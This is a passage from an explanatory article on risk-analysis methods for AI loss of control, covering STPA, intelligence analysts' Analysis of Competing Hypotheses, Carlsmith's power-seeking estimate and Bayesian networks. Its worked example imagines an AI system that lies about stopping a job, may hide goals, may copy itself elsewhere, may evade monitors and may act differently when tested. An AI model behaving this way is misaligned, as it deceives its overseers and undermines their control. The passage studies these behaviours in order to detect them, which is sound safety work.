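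The first part of this reply is convincing, because a fault tree can include any event, and the decision to ignore a warning (R) involves no broken part. The other two parts are less helpful for AI. There are no records of past AI catastrophes that could reflect the quality of a company's management. And if one of the main ways to lose control of a system is for staff to gradually trust it too much, an assessment that stops being valid when this happens omits much of the risk. The two approaches are compatible, however. Zio (2016), in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, finds that Leveson's approach may reduce surprises but needs to be combined with other methods to support decisions about risk. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, also argues for bringing the two fields together.

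### STPA step by step

Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control, in which someone gives instructions, something carries them out, and information comes back. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for ways this can go wrong. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues explain its four steps in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Here are the steps applied to the invented story.

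1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that people want to prevent, here a catastrophe. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, such as an AI system with more access than the company can take back.
2. Draw who directs what, and who hears back. The executives direct the monitoring team and decide whether the AI system runs. The system sends its work to the team, and the team sends warnings to the executives. Arrows pointing down are instructions, and arrows pointing up are feedback.
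3. For each instruction, ask how it could be unsafe. STPA asks about four cases: not giving the instruction, giving it, giving it at the wrong time, and applying it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each unsafe case might happen. These explanations are called loss scenarios.

The third step does much of the work. Here are its questions for the executives' order to shut the system down.

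| Case | How it could be unsafe |
|---|---|
| They don't give the order | Monitoring has revealed the system's goals, but they keep it running |
| They give the order | The system also runs the company's security software, so other AI systems go unwatched |
| They give it at the wrong time | The system has already copied itself outside the company |
| It lasts the wrong length of time | Staff restart the system before they understand what happened |

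The first case is R, and the third is the late shutdown that the original story omitted. The other two are new. In the fourth step, the analyst asks why, for example, the order might come late. The warning might sit in a queue, or the rules might require a committee to meet first. An analyst looking for failures could easily miss either cause, because everyone has followed the procedure and nothing has failed.

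### What analysts have found with it

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of how an AI company could safely use a research system it doesn't fully trust, and found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that were not explicit in the sketch. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis. The hazards included emailing a report with unresolved errors.

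The broadest application so far is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which combined STPA with two related methods to examine a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally. The researchers reconstructed the company from public documents. They found four important tasks for which developers' published frameworks and the relevant laws name nobody responsible, including pausing a deployment and reporting incidents. Someone has the authority to expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody has a matching authority to reduce it. (Companies may have settled these matters privately.)

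Other findings concern problems of timing and slow change that testing the model by itself would not reveal. Some companies review an agent's work only after it has finished a session, so a warning can arrive after the code is in use. The same policies govern the developers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitors, so if staff gradually relax those policies to save effort, all the safeguards weaken together. There is also a reinforcing loop in which the agent writes code and tests, reviewers accept them, and the agent then reads them as background for its next task. Over months, the standard for judging the agent's work comes to reflect the agent's own judgements, including any consistent mistakes.

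A fault tree might also have found these problems. The researchers rejected fault trees in advance, arguing that they trace accidents to the failure of individual parts, and did not try one on the same company. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The evidence from outside AI also lacks a comparison with other methods. In a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the time spent, but the estimate of prevented incidents was made in hindsight, and the pilot doesn't show what two engineers using a different method would have found. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) credits the systems approach with large reductions in accident rates, particularly in aviation, where many other things have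 also improved.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that different people working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control diagrams and find different hazards. The paper does not rank its findings, because the public record has no data on how often each problem occurs. A company would therefore get a long list of things that could go wrong without learning which to fix first. One of the two companion methods also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best in imperfect conditions, which is false if an AI system is deliberately evading its monitors.

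STPA suits the invented story because the company's executives can give orders to a system that is supposed to obey them. But Barrett and colleagues say that their version doesn't yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves or systems that nobody controls as a whole. Gradual disempowerment involves the last kind. No one directs a country's economy or culture, so the analyst has no single controller to put at the top of the diagram.

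## Weighing evidence between rival hypotheses: the record from intelligence analysis

The diagrams described so far show what could happen. An analyst may also need to explain something that has already happened, using evidence that fits more than one explanation. Suppose a company tells its AI research system to stop a long computing job. The system reports that it has done so, but the job is still running. The system may have a goal that nobody intended (claim B in the invented story), training may have left it with a habit of claiming success, or it may have noticed that it was in a test and reacted to that.

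Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when informants may be lying, and their agencies teach a procedure for handling it called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). ACH uses a table instead of boxes and arrows, but both methods are based on the idea that people reason better when they write down each step. Researchers have tested that idea on working analysts.

### From Heuer's articles to an Act of Congress

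Richards Heuer spent 24 years in CIA operations and retired in 1979, according to CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote a series of articles on how analysts' own minds mislead them, which the agency later published as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In 2010 he and Randolph Pherson published a handbook of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures that intelligence agencies use to make reasoning explicit and reduce bias, and one of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH).

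For years these techniques were optional. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 then exposed serious intelligence failures. Some of the evidence on Iraq's biological weapons came from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his claims, as Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. Congress responded to these failures with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004.

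This law requires the Director of National Intelligence to make sure that agencies carry out "alternative analysis" where appropriate and follow "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Although Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) say in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that the law mandated structured techniques, the sections that set these requirements don't name any. The agencies made structured techniques a staple of their training anyway, and Britain introduced similar reforms.

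Few people checked whether the techniques worked. For the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found that none of their agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. Heuer himself had pointed out in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the responsibility or funding to test the techniques.

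### ACH step by step

The company in the example has three hypotheses about its AI system.

- Goal: the system has a stable aim of keeping the job running and lied to protect it.
- Habit: training rewarded reports of success, so the system tends to claim success whatever has happened. It has no further aim.
- Test: the system recognised a test and reacted to that. It would not do the same in ordinary work.

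The words "no further aim" are necessary because ACH requires mutually exclusive hypotheses, and a stable goal would also be a product of training.

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the procedure, which has eight steps.

1. List the hypotheses, with help from people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, rating how well that item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Heuer wanted analysts to go row by row so that they would not simply collect support for their favourite.
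4. Delete any item that fits all the hypotheses equally well, since it can't help to choose between them.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
6. Check how far the result depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
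8. List future observations that would change the ranking.

The company's table below uses invented percentages to show how likely each item would be if the hypothesis were true. A percentage below 15% is rated −2, 15–35% is −1, 35–65% is 0, 65–85% is +1, and anything higher is +2.

| Evidence | Goal | Habit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system falsely reports that it has stopped the job | +1 (70%) | +1 (70%) | +1 (70%) |
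| It does so again when a second team gives the order | +2 (90%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| It does so in ordinary work, with no sign of a test | +1 (80%) | 0 (50%) | −2 (10%) |
| It truthfully reports failing at an unrelated task | +2 (90%) | 0 (40%) | 0 (50%) |
| It ignores an unguarded chance to copy the job elsewhere | −1 (25%) | +1 (80%) | +1 (80%) |
| ACH total | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Step 4 removes the first row, the original lie. It is the most alarming item on the list, but it is equally likely under all three hypotheses, so it doesn't favour any of them. On the other four rows, ACH ranks Habit first, Goal second and Test third.

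### The same evidence under Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule that probability theory gives for updating a belief on new evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

The rule is easier to follow with counts, starting with 1,000 systems of each kind. Of the 1,000 with the goal, 900 would lie to the second team, 720 of those would also lie in ordinary work, 648 of those would truthfully report the unrelated failure, and 162 of those would ignore the chance to copy the job. The same calculation leaves 80 systems with the habit and 20 that were reacting to a test. These counts assume that the four items are independent within each kind. Of the 262 systems that match all the evidence, 162 have the goal, so its probability is 62%. The probability of Habit is 31%, and that of Test is 8%.

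Bayes' theorem therefore ranks Goal first, whereas ACH ranked Habit first. ACH favors Habit because little of the evidence counts against it, even though Habit didn't make most of that evidence likely. Goal made three of the four items likely, but ACH ranks it lower because of the fourth.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule of ignoring support comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. His point applies to universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but not as well to claims about a particular case, such as "this system has a stable goal", which a single observation will rarely settle either way. In this example, an analyst who broke the rule and added up all the ratings would get 4 for Goal, 1 for Habit and −1 for Test, the same order that Bayes' theorem gives.

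ACH also doesn't record how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. Suppose a sceptic thinks that out of 1,000 systems caught in such a lie, 50 would have the goal, 800 would have the habit, and 150 would be reacting to a test. The same evidence then leaves about 8, 64 and 3 of these systems, so the probability of Goal is only 11%. The sceptic and someone who started with equal odds could fill in identical tables and never notice that their whole disagreement lies in the starting figures.

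Analysts who agree about the evidence can also rank the hypotheses differently because they use the rating scale differently. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against B. Each analyst gives A a total of −5, but they differ over how strong an item must be to get a −2, so their totals for B are −6, −5 and −3. The first analyst therefore ranks A first, the second has a tie, and the third ranks B first.

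### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group took ACH training and had to use the method. The other took the training only after the experiment and could work as it liked.

Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up, how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% probability that he is from Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Acanda comes last because it makes up only 5% of the population. If the four tribes were equally large, the same traits would make Acanda the most likely at 36%, just ahead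 of Conda at 33%.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) then went through the same analysts' written work to see what they had actually done. The table combines results from both papers.

| Measure | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
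| Correlation between a trait's rated and real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Picked the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The untrained group was slightly more accurate, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the difference between the two sums could also be due to chance. Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make assessments worse. These figures are too weak to support that conclusion, but they also provide no evidence that ACH improves assessments. Neither group did well compared with random numbers, which would have been off by 33 points.

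ACH did make the trained analysts much better at telling which traits were useful, as one might expect from a method that makes people compare every item with every hypothesis. But this did not make their answers more accurate. In the untrained group, the analysts who recognised the useful traits also tended to give better probabilities, while in the ACH group there was almost no such link. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that working along the rows makes people think about each item of evidence, but that they still combine the items with the crude adding-up rule.

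Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed that rule and relied on inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. An earlier study reported that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. British Defence Intelligence uses the name ACH for a different method, in which analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores. The experiment therefore tests ACH as people use it after half a day's training, and can't show how well analysts would have done if they had followed the rule.

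### Repairing the answers afterwards

The four tribes covered every possibility and did not overlap, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The totals of 154% and 177% are another case of the unpacking effect. Mandel and colleagues corrected each analyst's figures by replacing them with the closest set that adds up to 100%. For instance, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the corrected figures would be 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

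This correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Groups of only three analysts were enough to get most of the benefit from averaging.

These figures overstate the improvement. Mandel and colleagues also averaged random numbers and found that the error fell by a similar amount, because averages of random numbers settle near 25% for each tribe. Someone who ignored all the evidence and answered 25% for each of the four tribes would have been off by only about 13 points, a smaller error than the typical analyst's even after correction. The ranking of the tribes gives stronger evidence that averaging helped. It came closer to the correct order as Mandel and colleagues averaged more analysts' answers, but did not improve in this way when they averaged random numbers.

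Correcting probabilities in this way requires knowing how they should fit together, which a logic tree shows. In the invented story, "monitoring reveals nothing" and "monitoring reveals the goals, and the executives carry on" exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If someone gave them 70% and 50%, a computer could instantly find and correct the error. The correction can't add a hypothesis that nobody listed or supply information the analysts lack.

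### Vaguer evidence, and other tests

Real intelligence reports seldom give exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, six cases of graffiti and asked whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and from two informants graded for reliability on a scale that NATO uses. Participants first gave the probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could calculate the answer each person's own figures implied. About half then used ACH, after a short introduction.

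ACH made little difference. Both groups gave the two possibilities a combined probability of more than 100%, and both stayed far too close to 50–50. Their answers were on average 13 points away from 50–50, though their own figures implied 33 points. The six cases formed three pairs, with the same evidence pointing in opposite directions, so a consistent person would have given mirror-image answers within each pair. ACH users missed this symmetry by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. ACH users also let worthless evidence affect their ratings, which moved about a third as much for an informant whose word was no better than a coin toss as for one whose word was certain.

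The other experiments are mostly small. Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people evidence that first pointed one way and later another, and measured confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for one's first choice. ACH reduced this bias in people without experience of analysis but not in those with experience, who had shown less of it to begin with. Both results are uncertain because the 24 people were split across four conditions. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that people playing the part of analysts gave less coherent probabilities after using ACH than before. They also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence.

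Two additions to analysts' methods have done better. In a study of 20 students that Dhami and colleagues describe, some used plain ACH and others used a version that also had them state their premises and consider critical questions, much as an argument map does. The second group stated more of its assumptions and reasoned in a more repeatable way, though nobody knows whether it reached better answers. Mandel (2015) taught intelligence analysts to lay out problems as trees of counts, like the 1,000 systems of each kind above. The share of analysts who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the training to 83% afterwards.

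### The dispute over structured techniques

Heuer and Pherson, as quoted by Artner and colleagues, defend these techniques by saying that one has "face validity" if it addresses a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed. But the experiments try to measure whether it does succeed. Coulthart (2017) reviewed the evidence on 12 core techniques and judged ACH effective, with "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reply that the studies behind this verdict were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured accuracy.

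In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock go further, arguing that the techniques correct for bias in only one direction and may push someone without that bias into the opposite one. Confirmation bias makes people overrate support for a favourite hypothesis, but an analyst who follows ACH to the letter gives support no weight at all, which is how Goal lost to Habit. Similarly, Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, so training those analysts against overconfidence would have made their forecasts worse. Chang et al. also say that every extra step that calls for a judgement can add noise, meaning that the same evidence leads to different answers. The gap between 22 and 18 points in the graffiti cases is consistent with this, though it is small.

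Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the tribe experiment was nothing like their work. The researchers gave the analysts all four hypotheses, told them that the information was accurate, and fitted the material on a page or two. Mandel and colleagues answer that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That is reasonable for combining evidence, but ACH is also meant to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible explanation and never looking for a second. An experiment that gives everyone the full list of hypotheses can't show whether ACH does this.

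Other supporters put less weight on accuracy. They say that the techniques let colleagues and readers see how analysts reached a judgement and challenge it. This is a good reason to write an analysis down, but only if the written version reflects the analyst's actual reasoning. In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 trained analysts gave a final conclusion that didn't match their own table, so a reviewer who checked those tables would not have been checking the reasoning behind the conclusions. There is also little evidence that ACH helps groups. In one study, all nine groups of three students used a shared version, and confirmation bias persisted, most strongly in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs.

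RAND's own evidence is a little more favourable, but it concerns other techniques. Artner and colleagues read 63 American intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and found that 18 visibly used a structured technique, usually alternative scenarios and never ACH. Those papers generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the rest tended to assume that current trends would continue. The reviewers knew which papers used a technique, and a paper that presents several scenarios will cover more outcomes almost by definition. Still, wider coverage is worth having, and a test of accuracy on a fixed list of tribes could not measure it.

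In the RAND interviews, analysts complained most often about time. Advocates say that starting a structured technique early saves editing time later.

### Joining the techniques to forecasting

A newer proposal is to keep structured techniques and add forecasts that events can prove right or wrong. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (RAND, May 2026), Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro propose using forecasting alongside scenario planning, red-team analysis (in which a group argues against the prevailing view) and the other established methods.

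Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe one way of doing this in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint project of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team writes scenarios, breaks them down into the forces that drive them and the signals that would show each force at work, and turns the signals into questions with definite answers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers. The team uses these probabilities to update the scenarios, and re-examines its assumptions when an answer is surprising. RAND's forecasters use a similar method, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* traces to intelligence agencies' structured techniques.

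This could fix a weakness in ACH's last step, in which analysts list future observations that would change the ranking. The trained analysts in the tribe experiment listed 68, and Dhami and colleagues judged that 27 of them could have counted either for or against the analyst's conclusion, depending on the circumstances. A forecasting question can be less ambiguous. For example, the company might ask whether its system will make a false report in more than 5% of ordinary jobs next month, and write down beforehand how likely that is under each of Goal, Habit and Test.

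Some evidence also suggests that the forecasting half works. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared forecasts that American analysts made in a classified prediction market, where they could see the group's combined estimate, with forecasts on the same questions from ordinary intelligence work. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate.

### Which evidence would explain the lie?

ACH is most useful to the company at step 4, which identifies the items that separate the hypotheses. For Test, the important row is the false report in ordinary work, which is eight times as likely if the system has the goal as if it was only reacting to a test. That ratio assumes the work looked ordinary to the system. If the system saw signs of a test that the company missed, the row loses most of its value as evidence.

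Goal and Habit are harder to tell apart. The lie to the second team and the truthful report of an unrelated failure each favour Goal by only about two to one, and the ignored chance to copy the job favours Habit by about three to one. The lie to the second team may not count as new evidence. If that team copied the first team's instructions word for word, the system would probably have answered the same way whatever the reason for the first lie. Starting from equal odds, removing that row changes the probabilities from 62% for Goal and 31% for Habit to 47% and 42%.

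Step 6 is to consider what would follow if an item were misleading, and here the ignored chance to copy the job may be. A system with a goal to protect might see an unguarded machine as a trap and leave it alone. If so, its restraint is equally likely under Goal and Habit, say 80%, and the probability of Goal rises from 62% to 84%, or from 11% to 28% for the sceptic. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence against a hidden goal whenever the system could have guessed that someone was watching.

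A better test would make Goal and Habit predict opposite answers. The company could wait until a job has finished, tell the system that it will extend unfinished jobs and close finished ones, and ask whether this one is finished. A system with a habit of claiming success would truthfully say yes, while one that wanted to keep the job running would have a reason to say no. If the system would tell this lie 60% of the time under Goal and 3% under Habit, a single lie would make even the sceptic think Goal about two and a half times as likely as Habit. A truthful answer would be much weaker evidence, since a cautious system that wanted to keep the job running might decide that lying was too risky.

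None of this helps if the right explanation is missing from the table. The command that stops jobs might be faulty, so that the system issues it, receives a confirmation and honestly passes that on. In that case, the evidence in each of the last four rows of the table might be 90% likely. If the faulty command were added as a fourth hypothesis with equal starting odds, its probability would be 71% and Goal would fall to 18%. An engineer could check for the fault in a few minutes by running the command by hand.

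## Putting probabilities on a diagram

The percentages in the invented story served only to show how the arithmetic works. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did similar arithmetic with figures he believed. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided one argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He multiplied their probabilities using the chain rule, which holds for any events:

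P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand what power would gain them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
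| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do, say, over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to produce an increase of this size. For example, 74%, 91%, 46%, 74%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10%, and few people could say whether their probability for the first premise is 65% or 74%.

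The estimate covers only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power because of problems with their objectives.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks calculations like this tend to produce probabilities that are too low. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of clearing each one put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, and he won the nomination. One surprise can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but the hurdles were plainly connected. A candidate who has cleared four of them is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of clearing the fifth should be higher than 50%.

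Yudkowsky also objects that people are reluctant to call a step nearly certain, so a longer list of steps lowers their estimate. This happened when a sceptic split D into four steps. He adds that people forget the outcome could happen without some of the steps.

The fifth premise in Carlsmith's chain is the easiest to get wrong in this way, because the reader has to imagine a world in which companies have already deployed power-seeking systems and lost a trillion dollars to them. Such a world is probably worse at stopping dangerous AI than ours appears to be, so someone who thinks about today's world instead will choose too low a figure.

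Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2022), argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. In his account, at least one careful organisation must have enough time to build a safe system. Researchers must spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, often without an advanced system to study. The organisation must also tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90%. He gave no figures for the separate conditions, but three conditions at 40% each would give a 6.4% chance of survival.

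Carlsmith breaks catastrophe into several uncertain conditions, Soares does the same for survival, and each finds the outcome he analyzed unlikely. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related criticism of Carlsmith's framing, which asks how the world might fail to avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Even if no AI system has seized power by 2070, the danger may remain after that date.

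A single step can also happen in many ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for AI to quickly outperform humans at science. This argument supports a high probability for one step, and someone could accept it and still use Carlsmith's chain.

Soares's version has gaps as well. A commenter on his post pointed out that it treats an early rogue system's victory over humanity as nearly certain without listing this as a premise. Another complained that it leaves out the possibility that warning shots lead to a huge effort to avert disaster. Soares had dismissed warning shots as wishful thinking, citing the American government's response to COVID-19.

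Defenders of splitting the argument can reply that the chain rule is exact, so any error must be in the numbers or the choice of routes. Carlsmith wrote "given the earlier premises" into every step and added an appendix on the problems of multi-step arguments. He also said he mainly hoped to make the debate more productive, whatever the figure. Splitting the argument at least lets critics dispute a specific number, such as the 40% in the third premise.

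The best safeguard is to calculate both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of survival. Suppose someone estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's premises and a 10% chance of survival from a list like Soares's. If the two lists cover the same kind of catastrophe and the same period, the figures should add up to 100%. The 85-point shortfall shows how much the answer depends on the choice of list, and the person has to find out which steps were given too low a probability or which routes are missing.

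### Steps that share a cause

Soares anticipated the objection that he was making the same mistake in reverse. He agreed that his conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He therefore said that listing more problems could not lower his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

A small example shows how much a common cause can matter. Two steps each have a probability of 50%. If they are independent, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Now suppose that a common cause makes both steps 90% likely half the time and 10% likely the other half. Each step still has an average probability of 50%, but the probability of both is

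0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst multiplies the first step's 50% by the probability of the second step given the first, rather than by 50% again. That conditional probability is 82%, because the favourable half is much more likely once the first step has happened.

The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. Ten independent steps at 50% each have a joint probability of about 0.1%, but with the common cause it is about 17%. When there are alternative routes to catastrophe, a common cause lowers the probability instead. If either of two events at 50% would be enough, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if they are independent but 59% with the common cause, because the routes tend to be open or closed together. Ignoring a common cause can therefore make an estimate too low when it is based on a long chain and too high when it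 is based on many routes.

Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. One reason is the work involved in accounting for them. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection.

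### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network includes the common cause as a node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for every combination of its parents' states.

In the invented story, monitoring may reveal nothing (C) and nobody may be able to restore control (D). Both are more likely if the system can outwit its overseers, so a new node, K, represents that ability and has arrows to C and D. Suppose K has a probability of 50% and the other probabilities, for a system with unintended goals, are as follows.

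| | If K is true | If K is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring reveals nothing (C) | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Nobody can restore control (D) | 70% | 10% | 40% |

The system still has a 40% chance of having unintended goals (B), and the executives still ignore 30% of warnings. If K is true, a system with unintended goals keeps running with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%. If K is false, the figure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

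0.4 × (0.5 × 0.86 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.1) = 12.9%.

The event tree gave 10.4% with the same averages. The results differ because the systems that escape monitoring are mostly the ones hardest to control. D has a probability of 40% across all systems with unintended goals, but about 50% among those that keep running. An expert who gives the first probability where the diagram requires the second will underestimate the risk.

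Analysts can also enter evidence at any node and recalculate the probabilities at the others. Suppose the monitoring team, which never raises false alarms, reports that it has found nothing. The probability that the system has unintended goals falls from 40% to 25%, but the probability of catastrophe rises from 12.9% to 14.5%. This is because a system that has unintended goals despite this report can probably outwit its overseers, and the company has lost its chance of a timely warning.

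The tables can become unmanageable. A yes/no node with k yes/no parents needs 2^k probabilities, so three parents require 8 and ten require 1,024. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut called the "noisy OR" for cases where each parent can cause the event on its own. It needs only one probability per parent. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a network by tricking an employee and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

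A noisy OR usually includes a "leak", the probability that an unlisted cause produces the effect. With a leak of 10%, the attacker's chance rises to about 50%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they accept that they have not included every path. Setting it to zero has the same effect as omitting the "other" branch from a fault tree.

Like fault trees, networks can't contain loops, because the calculation has to start somewhere. The usual workaround is to add a new node for each time period. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it adds many parameters and much uncertainty.

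### From benchmark scores to damage

Two current proposals apply these ideas to AI, and both begin with cyberattacks, where there is some data. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, use a six-step method to estimate how much harm a particular kind of attack does in a year.

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives about 560 possibilities in their example, which they cut down using historical records and plausibility.
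2. Break each scenario into factors. The expected annual damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success. With invented figures, 100 gangs × 20 attempts × 5% × $200,000 comes to $20 million.
3. Estimate each factor without AI. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
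4. Choose a measure of what AI systems can do, such as a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how an AI system with a given score would change each factor. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They then discuss their answers and revise them.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

A single probability doesn't show how unsure an expert is, so the team turns each answer into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that can be narrow, wide or lopsided. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a related curve with adjustable limits. A computer then picks one value from each curve, multiplies them and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible damage. This procedure is called Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, the computer takes all its values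 from the same expert, so that an expert's general pessimism affects the whole calculation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It measures AI capability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, one drawn from hacking contests and the other from real software flaws. In seven scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In some of these, AI mainly led to more attacks, while in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

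These results depend heavily on who supplied the numbers. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because it required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the figures for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates widened the gap, since halving each of three quantities reduces their product to an eighth. The human experts predicted a much greater increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as great.

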